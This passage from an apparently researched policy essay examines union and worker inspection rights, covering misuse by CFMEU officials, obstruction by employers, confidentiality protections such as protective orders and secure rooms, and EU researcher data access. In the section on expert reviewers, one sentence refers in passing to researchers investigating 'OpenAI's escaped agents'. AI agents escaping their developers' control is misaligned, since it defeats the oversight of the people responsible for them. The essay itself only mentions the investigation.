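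| **US labour law and contracts** | Unions with bargaining rights | Relevant information, and whatever the contract adds | Bargaining, a grievance or a contract clause | Sometimes the union's own expert | Only in some cases, as with the noise measurements at Holyoke |

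## How inspection rights are misused and which controls work

Business groups in New South Wales fear that unions will use software inspections for purposes other than safety. There is precedent in Australia's building industry, where union officials have repeatedly used safety powers to pressure builders, and some have bullied government inspectors. Courts have also fined builders for keeping union officials out.

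### What misuse looks like

Suppose a union is negotiating pay with a builder. If a union official arrives on the morning of a large concrete pour and insists on a long inspection of a minor hazard, the delay could cost the builder a lot of money. The hazard may be real, so no one can tell from the inspection alone whether the official came about the hazard or the pay.

Union officials can also use a safety visit to recruit members, as American employers fear they will under the walkaround rule. Australian law has given officials an incentive to do this, because they must give the employer 24 hours' notice to talk to workers but have often been able to arrive unannounced if they suspect a safety breach. Lawyers at Colin Biggers & Paisley described officials who came without notice to hold discussions and then changed their stated reason to an imminent risk to workers.

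Some conduct is disruptive whatever the motive. Queensland Parliament published a list of 120 disputes and complaints about entry to worksites on safety grounds, most of them apparently from 2014 and 2015. In one case, four union officials jumped a fence to get onto a site. In another, an official interrupted the morning briefing and refused to leave, so the managers cancelled it.

The worst misuse is harassment. Watson's *Violence in the Queensland CFMEU* describes how the Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union (CFMEU) posted edited videos of government safety inspectors on Facebook. Shortly after one of these posts, a worker came at the inspector in the video with a running angle grinder and threatened to beat him up.

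Employers can abuse their position too. They can obstruct an inspection by locking the gate, disputing the paperwork or making the official wait, and they can retaliate against the worker who complained.

### How the Australian permit scheme works

Most Australian states and territories base their safety laws on the same model, with local changes. SafeWork NSW's *Guide to workplace right of entry* (2025) sets out the version in New South Wales:

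1. **Permit.** The union applies to the state's Industrial Relations Commission. The official must have completed safety training and must already hold an ordinary entry permit under federal or state industrial law. To issue a federal one, the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, must be satisfied that the official is a "fit and proper person". It considers matters such as convictions for violence and past penalties under industrial law. The safety permit lasts three years, according to SafeWork NSW's *Entry permits*.
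2. **Suspicion.** Before entering, the official must reasonably suspect a safety breach that affects a worker the union can represent. A worker's complaint, a hazard visible from the street or a news report can be enough. The employer doesn't get to decide whether the suspicion is reasonable.
3. **Notice.** The official gives written notice as soon as practicable after entering. Seeing employee records, or documents that another business holds, requires between 24 hours' and 14 days' notice.
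4. **Inspection.** The official can look at anything relevant to the suspected breach, talk to the affected workers and copy documents directly relevant to it. The official may warn people in serious danger but can't order them to stop work or tell the employer what to fix.
5. **Conduct.** Officials must show their permit on request and follow the site's safety rules. They must not intentionally and unreasonably disrupt work or obstruct anyone.
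6. **Disputes.** A SafeWork inspector can give an opinion but can't settle the dispute. The Industrial Relations Commission can make a binding order.
7. **Penalties.** Courts can fine officials, unions and employers who break these rules, and officials can lose their permits. In South Australia, SAET's *WHS entry permits* explains, the tribunal first asks the official to show why it should not revoke the permit, and it can suspend the permit in the meantime.

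A person with a criminal record can still pass the character test. In June 2025 the Fair Work Commission gave a permit to a CFMEU official who had served a prison sentence for armed robbery and had been through rehabilitation since his conviction in 2014, according to FairWorkMate's *[2025] FWC 1486* (2025). Western Australia had no such test for its state permits until January 2025, when reforms described in the Western Australian Industrial Relations Commission's *Chief's Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) introduced one.

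### The construction union's record

In 2014 Australia's federal government set up a royal commission into unions under Dyson Heydon, a former High Court judge. The Royal Commission into Trade Union Governance and Corruption's *Final Report* (2015) found widespread misconduct in every part of the country except the Northern Territory. Most of it had nothing to do with safety inspections. Heydon wrote that officials used entry rights "as a means to apply industrial pressure and control worksites", according to Solidarity's *The Trade Union Royal Commission*, an article that calls the inquiry a "union bashing exercise". He thought abolishing the rights would be too radical. He wanted higher penalties for breaching the entry rules instead, up to A$180,000 for an organisation, Master Builders Victoria reported.

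Builders welcomed the royal commission's findings. In The Canberra Times' *Trade unions royal commission refers Canberra officials for investigation*, a builders' representative complained that unions had "cynically used" gaps in the entry laws to disrupt sites. But a royal commission chooses which cases to examine, so its findings show that misuse happened but not how common it was.

Union officials also had a possible way around the permit, because safety law lets a workplace's safety representative ask someone for help, and an official could claim to be that helper. In *Australian Building and Construction Commissioner v Powell* (2017), the Full Federal Court held that an official who enters a site at a representative's request still needs a federal entry permit. The ruling makes it harder for a union to send in someone who has lost a permit for bad conduct. It also prevents a representative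 from calling in the official she trusts most if that person has no permit, even if nobody has accused them of anything. No figures show whether misuse fell afterwards.

Court penalties did little to change the union's behaviour. Watson cites Fair Work Commission figures that 213 court proceedings between 2003 and 2024 led to what he calls 2,600 convictions and to A$28 million in fines. For the five years from 2019 to 2024, government lawyers counted 1,163 breaches and more than A$10 million in fines. That is about 230 breaches a year, compared with an average of about 120 over the whole period.

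These totals cover all breaches of industrial law, including unlawful strikes, so only some concern entry. The building industry's regulator also targeted the CFMEU, which would have raised the count. But other unions under the same regulator had far fewer breaches. The CFMEU had 55 times as many convictions as the next union, and many large unions had none.

Several judges concluded that the union treated fines as a cost of doing business. Watson argues that the union's reputation for breaking the law was worth more to it than the fines cost, because builders were afraid to resist. Judges tried ordering individual officials to pay their own fines, but Watson found payments in the union's records that defeated the purpose of these orders.

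In August 2024 the federal parliament passed a law to put the union's construction division under an outside administrator, Mark Irving. The division's leaders challenged the law, and the High Court upheld it in June 2025. Irving asked Watson to investigate violence in Queensland, where the administration had removed two of the branch's leaders. Watson interviewed 55 people and watched extensive video. The two former leaders declined to be interviewed, so he heard little of their side. The organisers still in their jobs told him they had never seen any violence from the union, a claim he called "laughable".

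It is too early to tell whether the administration has worked. Carter Newell's *Workplace Observer* reports a 2025 judgment that fined the union and four officials over entry breaches at Melbourne building sites, but courts often decide such cases years after the events. Irving has to report to the workplace minister every six months, according to DEWR's *Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union (CFMEU), Construction and General Division*. Those reports could allow a before-and-after comparison if they counted entries and complaints.

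One of the politicians Watson interviewed pointed out that the Australian Workers' Union (AWU) also represents building workers but isn't aggressive, and asked why it was so different from the CFMEU. The CFMEU used some of its worst tactics against the AWU. In March 2023 a dozen or more CFMEU members blocked three AWU organisers from attending a meeting that the contractor had approved, and pushed and dragged two of them. If both unions have similar entry rights and only one behaves like this, the cause is probably the organisation more than the right.

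### How common misuse is

Calculating a rate of misuse requires a count of the entries that went smoothly, and no public figure seems to include them. The nearest official count is of permits, in the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Minister Jul-Sep 2024* (2024), which covers every union with federal entry permits. From July to September 2024, the Commission issued 323 permits, suspended one, revoked none, and received requests to settle three entry disputes.

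Federal permits last up to three years. If every quarter were like this one, at most about 3,900 permits would be in force (323 × 12), with four suspensions and 12 disputes a year. That is roughly one suspension and three disputes per 1,000 permits each year. One quarter is a small sample, and these disputes include visits about pay. Many safety disputes never reach the Commission because a state inspector or the police deal with them.

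Queensland's list gives a closer look at one state. Of the 90 cases that name an industry, 87 are in construction. These are rough counts from the short descriptions, and a few incidents appear twice:

| What the list records | Cases out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Officials gave no notice, or not the required notice | about 50 |
| Someone called the police, or they attended | about 15 |
| Officials relied on a different right, for resolving safety issues | at least 6 |
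| The employer refused some or all access | at least 4 |
| The visit concerned pay or bargaining | 3 |

A law Queensland passed in April 2014 required 24 hours' notice, so in many of these cases the breach was probably the failure to give notice, which tells us little about motive. Some officials had an obvious safety reason, such as one who entered after part of the temporary structure that holds wet concrete had collapsed. In two other cases, inspectors found no safety issue or no imminent risk. Pay appears in only three of the 120, but an official using safety as a pretext would be unlikely to say so.

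A rough estimate of the share of visits that led to complaints requires an assumption about how often organisers visited sites. The dated cases run from June 2014 to May 2015, about a year. Watson puts the CFMEU's organisers in Queensland at roughly 40 for a later period. If 40 organisers each visited two sites a week for 50 weeks, they made 4,000 visits, and 120 complaints would be 3% of them. If they each visited a site every working day, it would be about 1%. These figures include some complaints about other unions and some that were mistaken, such as one from a builder who called for help because he thought the union was coming when it wasn't. They also leave out any builders who were too frightened to complain.

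A low overall rate of abuse can hide a serious problem in one place. An average across every union would make abuse of the right look very rare, even if one aggressive organiser visited the same builder's sites every week.

### How employers obstruct and retaliate

Builders have sometimes kept union officials out over trivial defects in the officials' paperwork. In *Ramsay v Menso*, as described by SafeWork NSW, two CFMEU officials tried to enter a building site after receiving photographs of unsafe-looking scaffolding through Facebook. The building firm's director refused to let them in without 48 hours' notice, which the law did not then require. One official had shortened his first name on the entry notice, and both had left out their middle names. The Full Federal Court ruled in 2018 that these discrepancies did not invalidate their right to enter and that the refusals were unlawful.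 A later Queensland law made the rule about minor errors explicit, according to WorkSafe Queensland's *Work Health and Safety and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024*.

Delay can obstruct an inspection as effectively as refusal. In March 2021, managers at a JW Land site in Canberra kept an official in the site office for about 48 minutes. He had come to follow up on problems that officials had found the day before, including holes in electrical boards and a lack of evacuation diagrams. The managers told him that several of the problems had been "closed out", asked for more details and suggested waiting for a government inspector. A court fined the company A$33,300 and two of its staff A$3,300 each, but not until 2024.

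The builder Richard Crookes Constructions had to pay A$190,000 for five breaches at two Sydney sites in 2020. Once, two SafeWork inspectors came to help but could not persuade the company to let the officials in. The inspectors then went in themselves and ordered the company to make safety improvements. The site evidently had safety problems, though SafeWork NSW doesn't say whether they were the hazards that the officials suspected.

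In a Queensland case, officials stayed for more than three hours after a manager disputed their right to be there. They called an inspector, who did not use any power to get them access, and police arrested the officials for trespass. According to Mondaq's *Overhaul of WHS Act right of entry dispute resolution process in Queensland*, the District Court held that officials may remain on site only to carry out their inquiries, and nobody had established that these officials were doing that.

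These disputes take too long to resolve. Fines may deter the next refusal, but by the time a court imposes them, the builder may have taken down the scaffolding and finished the building. An inspector who could make a binding decision at the gate would help both honest officials and builders faced with dishonest ones.

An employer can't dismiss an outside official, so she is in less danger of retaliation than the worker who called her. New South Wales law therefore lets officials keep that worker's name secret. An employer who refuses entry until the official reveals the name is breaking the law.

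Safety representatives who work at the site have no such anonymity. In 2009, Britain's data protection regulator seized a secret blacklist of 3,213 construction workers, which more than 40 firms had used to check job applicants. Some files recorded that a worker had raised safety concerns. These workers had used their legal rights, and some struggled to find work for years.

Fear can also keep people from taking on the role. *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report by Sweden's labour inspectorate, Arbetsmiljöverket, draws on focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations. Participants from the blue-collar unions said fear of falling out with managers and colleagues put people off, particularly those in insecure jobs. The number of representatives in these unions fell from 64,400 in 2012 to 54,500 in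 2020, although it rose in the white-collar and professional unions. The focus groups can't show how much of the fall was due to fear, because the organisations chose the participants, most of whom were experienced people rather than workers who had turned the role down.

Who inspects affects which abuse is more likely. A colleague has to keep working with the managers afterwards and could lose their job, which discourages both frivolous and justified inspections. An outside official is harder to intimidate but also harder to restrain.

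### Stopping work in Sweden

Swedish representatives can halt dangerous work until the inspectorate decides, but Australian officials have no equivalent power. Under Sweden's Work Environment Act, the danger to life or health must be immediate and serious, and the representative must first try to get the employer to deal with it if there is time. She is not liable for the cost of the stoppage, even if the inspectorate disagrees with her.

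A representative's power to stop dangerous work could give workers strong leverage in a pay dispute. The main protection is that an employer who objects can get a quick decision from the state. Arbetsmiljöverket, the Swedish Work Environment Authority, lists employers' requests for such decisions in its annual report for 2025 among the cases where it must carry out an inspection. The employer doesn't need to sue anyone or argue about the representative's motives, because the inspector decides only whether the work is dangerous enough to stop.

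Yearly counts of these stoppages, and of how many the inspectorate upheld, are hard to find, but contested ones are probably uncommon. Sweden has about 96,000 safety representatives, and the inspectorate carried out 28,531 inspections of all kinds in 2025. If one representative in ten had stopped work that year and the employer had objected, those cases would have taken up about a third of all inspections. These figures don't show whether the stoppages were justified, and employers may choose not to contest some unjustified ones to avoid a quarrel.

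Batch Mewing Lawyers' *New notice requirements for union right of entry in Qld* (2024) reports that safety representatives in Queensland may now order work to stop only for people in their own work group, and only if they reasonably believe that the risk is serious and imminent.

### Outside representatives at non-union mines

Some non-union American mines have had outside union representatives for decades. In 1990, miners at Thunder Basin, a Wyoming coal mine with about 500 non-union employees, chose two employees of the United Mine Workers of America to represent them. Federal mining law lets such representatives accompany government inspectors and ask for inspections. The rules required the company to post the representatives' names, but it refused, arguing that the union would use the role to organise on company property.

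In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), the US Supreme Court ruled only that the company had to take its objection through the mine safety agency's review process before going to court. It did not decide whether outsiders could serve as miners' representatives. Later that year, in *Kerr-McGee Coal Corp. v. FMSHRC*, a federal appeals court held that they could, even where the miners had no union. The court recognised that a union might abuse the role but did not consider that a reason to exclude outsiders altogether.

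These rulings have stood for more than 30 years, so mining should provide evidence of whether organisers misuse such a right. But it is hard to find counts of how many non-union mines have outside representatives or how often operators complain about them. The cases settle what the law allows but do not test the employers' prediction.

### What each control achieves and costs

None of these controls has been properly tested. For most of them, the best evidence is a count with nothing to compare it to, or a firsthand impression.

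| Control | Evidence that it reduces misuse | Cost to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Training and character test | No comparison; people with permits still broke the rules | Low, unless permits take a long time |
| Reasonable suspicion | No direct evidence | High for hidden harms, because it rules out routine checks |
| Advance notice to the employer | Weak; Queensland's complaints continued after it passed the 2014 rule | High for anything the employer can change in a day |
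| Notice to the regulator | No published results | Low, if officials need not wait for an inspector |
| Fines on the union | Poor; the CFMEU went on breaking the law | None directly |
| Fines that officials must pay themselves | Unclear, because the union got round them | May make honest officials too cautious |
| Suspending or revoking permits | Removes one person's right to enter; no wider evidence | Loses an experienced inspector |
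| Video recording | Encouraging, but anecdotal | Workers may not want to talk on camera |
| Quick state decision on a stoppage | No counts | Low, if the inspectorate is competent |

Revoking an official's entry permit penalises them more directly than a fine, which their union can pay for them. In May 2026 Western Australia's tribunal revoked a senior CFMEU organiser's permit for "aggressive and intimidatory conduct", according to Business News' *CFMEU organiser's right of entry revoked* (2026). The union can still send someone else, so revocation works better against one official's misconduct than against a whole branch's.

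Governments argue about advance notice more than any other control. Queensland introduced a 24-hour notice requirement in 2014, later dropped it and brought it back on 29 November 2024. The Queensland Government (2024) called it a "circuit breaker" that would stop the CFMEU "using safety as an industrial weapon" and give employers time to respond. The requirement removes one incentive for abuse, since a union official can no longer arrive unannounced by calling a recruitment visit a safety visit.

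The rule has an exception for a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *New government new safety rules* explains. Without it, an official who heard that people were working on a roof without harnesses would have to wait until the next day. But the exception restores some of the old incentive, because an official who wants to arrive unannounced can claim that the danger is imminent. It is also unlikely to cover slow harms such as back strain from a fast picking pace, which are among the easiest to conceal for a day.

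Grace Grace, the opposition's industrial relations spokesperson, objected that a visit about a danger to workers can't wait 24 hours, even if a visit to discuss bargaining can, according to OHS Reps' *QLD GOVT REVERSES NEW HSR POWERS BEFORE THEY BEGIN*. How much harm notice does depends on the hazard. A builder can't replace a ventilation system overnight, and if he repairs a scaffold before the official arrives, workers are safer. Notice does harm when an employer removes a hazard for the visit and lets it return afterwards. State inspectors evidently value surprise, since those in Sweden made 10,348 unannounced inspections in 2025, 11% more than the year before.

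Queensland has also removed powers before anyone could misuse them. Permit holders were due to gain the power to take photographs, videos and measurements from January 2025, and to ask the regulator for its enforcement notices from March 2026. The Queensland Government (2025) argued that the CFMEU would use the second power against employers, and parliament has since repealed it. The union's record made that fear reasonable, but a list of a company's past breaches would also have helped officials decide where to look.

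New South Wales made the opposite choice. *Recent Changes Made to the Rights of WHS Entry Permit Holders* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that since October 2025, permit holders there have been able to take photographs, run tests and follow up other suspected breaches they notice on site. One complaint on Queensland's list was about an official who walked around photographing things his notice had not mentioned, which could now be lawful in New South Wales. The CFMEU operates in both states, so counting entries, complaints and confirmed hazards in each would be a fair test of which approach works better.

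Under SafeWork SA's *Entry Permit Holder Policy (External)* (2024), union officials in South Australia must phone the regulator, not the employer, before entering a workplace if that is reasonably practicable, at any hour. An inspector joins them if workers are in immediate danger or the employer is reportedly obstructing the visit, and aims to arrive within 90 minutes in the Adelaide area. Visits can still surprise the employer, and the calls create a record of who went where and why. That record could also supply the missing rate. An earlier version, *Entry permit holder policy*, committed the regulator to reporting regularly how many entries officials notified and how many an inspector attended, but the figures are hard to find.

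An inspector's presence helps only if the inspector feels able to act. In Queensland, CFMEU officials intimidated inspectors so badly that from about 2018 inspectors had to attend in pairs when several officials were on site. In about 2021, one inspector told an organiser to stop swearing at a builder's safety adviser. Within minutes, the inspector's boss phoned and ordered him to leave.

The inspectors began wearing body cameras in 2022, mainly to counter the union's edited videos. Watson reports that officials also behaved markedly better once they knew the cameras were on, which he had not expected. His evidence is anecdotal because he doesn't give the number of incidents before and after, though he had received thousands of hours of the footage. South Australia also lets officials film, including anyone who obstructs them, but bans live streaming. In a software inspection, a log of every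 screen and file the official opened could serve the same purpose as a camera without filming any worker.

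## Protecting trade secrets, personal data and security during an inspection

Inspecting software can do harm even when the inspector behaves well, because it reveals information. Suppose the warehouse picker's safety representative gets full access to the pace software. Her notes might describe how the software sets targets, a method a rival vendor would like to copy. She would learn from the injury records which colleagues have bad backs. If she told her shift that the software lowers a target after two slow hours, some pickers might slow down on purpose and leave more work for everyone else. A password in her notebook could help a criminal get into the warehouse's systems.

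No single protection covers all these risks. Rivals and hackers are outsiders, so it may be enough for the representative to keep what she learns to herself. But her colleagues lose some privacy as soon as she reads their records, even if she tells no one. Gaming is harder to prevent, because the people who might game the system are the workers she is there to help. But gaming isn't always harmful. If pickers learned that the software penalised unsafe lifting and lifted more carefully to raise their scores, the inspection would have done some good.

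### A duty of confidentiality

The simplest protection lets the inspector see everything but forbids her to pass secrets on. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the authorities enforcing the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, and to ask only for data they strictly need. Section 28 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also limits what state inspectors can disclose, but it requires them to give workers' representatives the facts needed to keep workers informed about safety.

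Germany applies a similar duty to workers themselves. Under section 79 of the Works Constitution Act, works council members must not reveal or exploit trade secrets that they learn through the role if the employer has expressly told them the information is confidential. A member who breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year. The information must also be a genuine trade secret, so an employer can't extend the duty to ordinary information by labelling it confidential.

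A confidentiality duty does little to limit what an inspector can find, since she can still look at anything relevant. But any punishment comes after the damage, and someone first has to prove who leaked the information. An expert who later works for a rival vendor will also still know how the first vendor's software worked, even if she never shows anyone a document.

### An expert who reports only findings

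An employer may be more willing to open its files to an outside expert than to a union official. The expert examines everything but reports only the answers to agreed questions. For example, the expert might report that the software never lowers targets for people who have worked more than eight hours. That finding would be very useful to the picker's representative but almost useless to a rival. An expert could also confirm that a fraud detector treats two groups of drivers alike without revealing what triggers the detector.

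The inspection's findings then depend largely on who the expert is and which questions she is asked to answer. In the Alcotest case each side chose its own reviewer, but the researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents worked from questions agreed beforehand. An expert who has never worked in the warehouse might overlook something a picker would notice, such as targets that don't account for the time it takes to fetch a ladder. It would help if pickers wrote some of the questions and the expert could report any other safety problem she found.

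### A court's protective order

A protective order is a court order that sets out who may see a secret, on what conditions, and the penalties for revealing it. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, the secret was the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Prosecutors wanted to use the program's results against Pickett, and his lawyers asked for the code. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, objected that the code was a trade secret, and the trial court refused the request.

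LexBlog reports that the appeals court reversed that decision because withholding the code could substantially compromise Pickett's right to present a complete defence. An independent expert could examine the code before the trial judge decided whether to admit the DNA evidence, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). The clinic had filed a brief arguing for this result.

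Courts elsewhere had sided with the company. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey appellate court holds defendant entitled to source code* explains that the New Jersey judges called those rulings a "house of cards" because one court after another had repeated the same earlier remark without examining it. The judges weighed Pickett's need for the code against the company's interest in secrecy and said that the protective order must have "teeth", such as suspended licences, disciplinary action and criminal contempt. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes Judge Fasciale citing case studies that show software is "not immune from error".

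These threats deter some people more than others. A lawyer could lose her licence and an Australian union official could lose an entry permit, but a British safety representative has neither to lose. Protective orders are also slow, because they require a court case. The Pickett ruling came more than three years after the indictment, and it only allowed the review to go ahead.

A confidentiality order can also keep a finding from people who need it. In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert examine a DNA program written by New York City's crime laboratory. The expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without notice to users. Other defendants whose cases had relied on the program could not read the details until the judge lifted the order in 2017, at the request of the news organisation ProPublica.

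### Secure rooms and supervised queries

A secure room lets inspectors examine material without taking copies away. It may be a physical room or an online service where they run analyses and keep only the results. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets conditions for online services that researchers use to study platforms. Each researcher needs an individual login that opens only the approved data. The operator must keep a log of who gains access and provide enough computing power for the project.

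That last condition affects what inspectors can detect. The simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues suggest that inspectors could learn more about differences between groups from thousands of test runs in a secure room than from a printout of the code, though they might not catch a developer who swapped one of the model's responses for another.

In a supervised query, the employer's staff run the search while the representative watches. She could ask for back injuries per 1,000 hours at each pace without a password or seeing anyone's name. But the staff would choose which records to search, so she should compare the injury total with the accident records that British law already lets her copy.

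Companies can also leave material out of a secure room. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) examines the interfaces and "virtual data enclaves" through which platforms give researchers public data. It concludes from earlier research that these data differ from what ordinary users see, and that platforms decide which account types and historical records to include.

### Records without names

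Pseudonymised records replace each name with a code, so an inspector can follow the same worker over several months without knowing who it is. The person analysing the records should not hold the key that links codes to names. A revised draft of a German research data law would apply this principle at a new national data centre, where the office that handles identities and the office that does the research would have separate staff. Germany's state data protection authorities, the Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder (2026), welcomed the centre and the draft's criminal penalties for breaching research secrecy. But they objected to linking records through identifiers such as tax numbers, and to keeping data for up to 50 years.

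Removing names may not be enough to hide people's identities in a small group. A representative could easily recognise the only night-shift picker who was off work for six weeks starting in March. In 2008, researchers published the Facebook profiles of about 1,700 students at an American university without naming the students or the university. Others soon worked out that the university was Harvard, which made the students much easier to identify.

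Aggregated records, which give only totals, reveal less about individuals but can hide the harm. Suppose 8 of 200 warehouse pickers working at a normal pace injure their backs, and 10 of 100 working at a fast pace do. The injury rates are 4% and 10%, but a total for the whole warehouse would show only 18 injuries among 300 people, or 6%. To see the difference, the inspector has to ask for separate totals for each pace.

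Even totals can identify someone. If a report lists 18 injured people among 300 current pickers, and the next lists 17 among 299 after one person has left, readers can work out that the person who left had been injured. The employer could prevent this by adding or subtracting a random number, up to three, from each count. But the 8 and 10 injuries in the two groups being compared might then appear as 11 and 7, which would shrink the gap between their injury rates from 6 percentage points to 1.5. With a hundred times as many workers, the same adjustment would barely change the gap.

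Companies may prefer to share aggregated data for their own reasons. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the EU's rules on platform research never define "data", which lets platforms narrow the term to aggregated, anonymised datasets they have defined in advance.

| Protection | What an inspector could still detect in the picker's warehouse | What she would probably miss |
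|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality duty | Anything she is allowed to see and able to recognise | Little, though she may be unable to warn other warehouses |
| Expert who reports findings | Faults in the code or the rules for setting the pace | Problems outside the agreed questions |
| Protective order | Errors that affect the people in the court case | Harm to people outside the case, if the findings stay sealed |
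| Secure room or supervised queries | Differences between groups, and the effect of changing one detail | Records that the company leaves out |
| Pseudonymised records | Injuries that follow a faster pace for the same worker | Mistakes that only the worker could recognise, such as a shift she never worked |
| Aggregated records | Large gaps between groups that the inspector asked about | Harm to small groups, or to groups nobody counted separately |

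### The EU's trial with vetted researchers

The largest current trial of these protections is under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. They may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, and what platforms do about them. ChatGPT joined the list of covered services in August 2026 as a very large search engine, according to the European Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026).

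A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets each application. Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. This is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, *Open Sesame?*, 2026).

Under the 2025 delegated regulation, the coordinator has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it can justify the delay. Applicants must show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the project and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose their funding, explain why they need each kind of data and promise to publish the results free of charge. A drivers' union would probably need to work with a university.

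If the researchers pass, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request. Under Irish law, the platform "shall provide access", according to the Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it claims that it has no access to the data or that providing the data would create serious risks to the security of its service or to confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

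A platform that disagrees with the decision can ask for mediation at its own expense, though the coordinator doesn't have to take part. If every stage took its full standard time, about 33 weeks would pass between the application and the end of mediation. According to Mondaq, the Irish regulator can later end researchers' access if they no longer meet the conditions.

Coordinators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). The coordinators had still not approved any applications by 16 September, according to notes on a conference talk (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital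 Services Act in Search Engine Research*).

The Irish regulator had refused at least one application for data. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how their team requested TikTok data about paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened, and the regulator refused on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven conditions, including those on security and confidentiality. The team could not prove that its members were university researchers because their documents were not in one of the Irish regulator's official languages.

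Goanta and Iamnitchi's application failed before any request reached TikTok, so the company never had to claim a trade secret. They mostly blame their own preparation and defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, but a small union branch is unlikely to have any of these.

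Funding is another obstacle, because funders often want to know that researchers will get the data before they pay for a project, but researchers may need funding to complete the application for the data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes this as a vicious cycle that is hardest on independent and early-career researchers.

### Leaks by researchers, experts and regulators

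The best-known leak by a researcher happened under much weaker rules. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect data on Facebook users and their friends, and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2018, Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook's terms banned the transfer, but Kogan had his own copy of the data and no regulator had vetted him. Vetting for commercial interests and keeping the data in a secure room would both have made the leak harder. Careless storage was also common in this period, and Klinger and colleagues, who study platforms themselves, call researchers' past data management "sloppy".

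Experts sometimes break court orders on purpose. In 2006, David Egilman, a medical expert in lawsuits against the drug maker Eli Lilly, helped get sealed company documents to The New York Times. The newspaper reported that Lilly had played down its drug Zyprexa's links to weight gain and diabetes, which Lilly denied. Egilman later paid the company $100,000 to settle over the leak. The protective order didn't prevent the leak, and it had also kept patients from learning about a possible danger.

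Secrets held by regulators can leak even when no official misbehaves. In December 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency's systems and obtained documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine, some of which appeared online the following month. Inspectors who examine files on the company's premises don't create a second copy that hackers could steal.

None of these three people or bodies was a workers' representative. Famous cases can't show how often leaks happen, because that would also require a count of the inspections and reviews that ended without a leak.

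### When companies use secrecy to refuse access

Companies can also use these protections to refuse access that would do no harm. X, for example, cited data protection when it refused to give public data to researchers outside the EU. The law doesn't limit where researchers can live, and the European Commission rejected X's argument, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40*. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access. Bruns notes that platforms warned that researchers would mishandle sensitive data while the platforms themselves regularly sold the same data.

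A company may not need to refuse a request if outsiders don't know what to ask for. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that researchers must justify exactly which data they need, but may know too little about a platform's data to do so. The delegated regulation therefore requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data. So far, only a few catalogues contain meaningful information, according to Klinger and colleagues. The picker's representative would have the same problem if she didn't know that the software logged every change to a target.

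TikTok accepted 34% of applications for data access in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025. YouTube's acceptance rate rose from 33% to 61%. Neither company lists the common reasons for refusal in its disclosures, so the high early refusal rates could reflect obstruction, poor applications or both.

Some secrecy is also justified. The aptitude test in the *Detroit Edison* case would have been worthless once future candidates had seen the questions. Publishing the exact pattern that triggers a fraud check would help fraudsters, and describing an unrepaired security flaw would help hackers. A rule that ignored these risks would harm people who had nothing to do with the inspection.

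The EU requires the company to justify its objection, then changes how researchers get access. Under the delegated regulation, the coordinator considers whether the company has substantiated the risk, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the access conditions already reduce it. Commercial concerns don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can lead to stricter security. This is much better than leaving the decision to the employer, as the British rule initially does. But no coordinator is yet known to have applied the EU test to a real objection.

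In the warehouse, this approach would let an expert examine the vendor's formula without revealing it to rivals, and the employer would hand over injury counts for each pace. Secrecy is harder to protect when the formula itself causes the harm, for instance by raising each picker's target until she starts to make mistakes, because any useful warning would reveal how the software works. Britain's 1977 Regulations support disclosure here, since a company can't use their exception for business secrets just to hide a danger to workers.

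## Whether the case extends to AI developers and the public

The warehouse picker works at a known address for an employer she can name, and she and her colleagues can choose a representative. People exposed to a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task, often don't know that it has affected them or who developed it. The developer may be on another continent, and nobody has elected a representative for everyone the model might harm.

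### Where the workplace comparison breaks down

A British safety representative inspects a place that the employer controls. A general-purpose model may run inside thousands of products, so inspecting one of the developer's customers would show how that customer uses the model but little about how the developer trained it. Someone has to inspect the developer to learn that, and workplace inspection rights mostly don't extend beyond the employer. The new power in New South Wales has the same limit.

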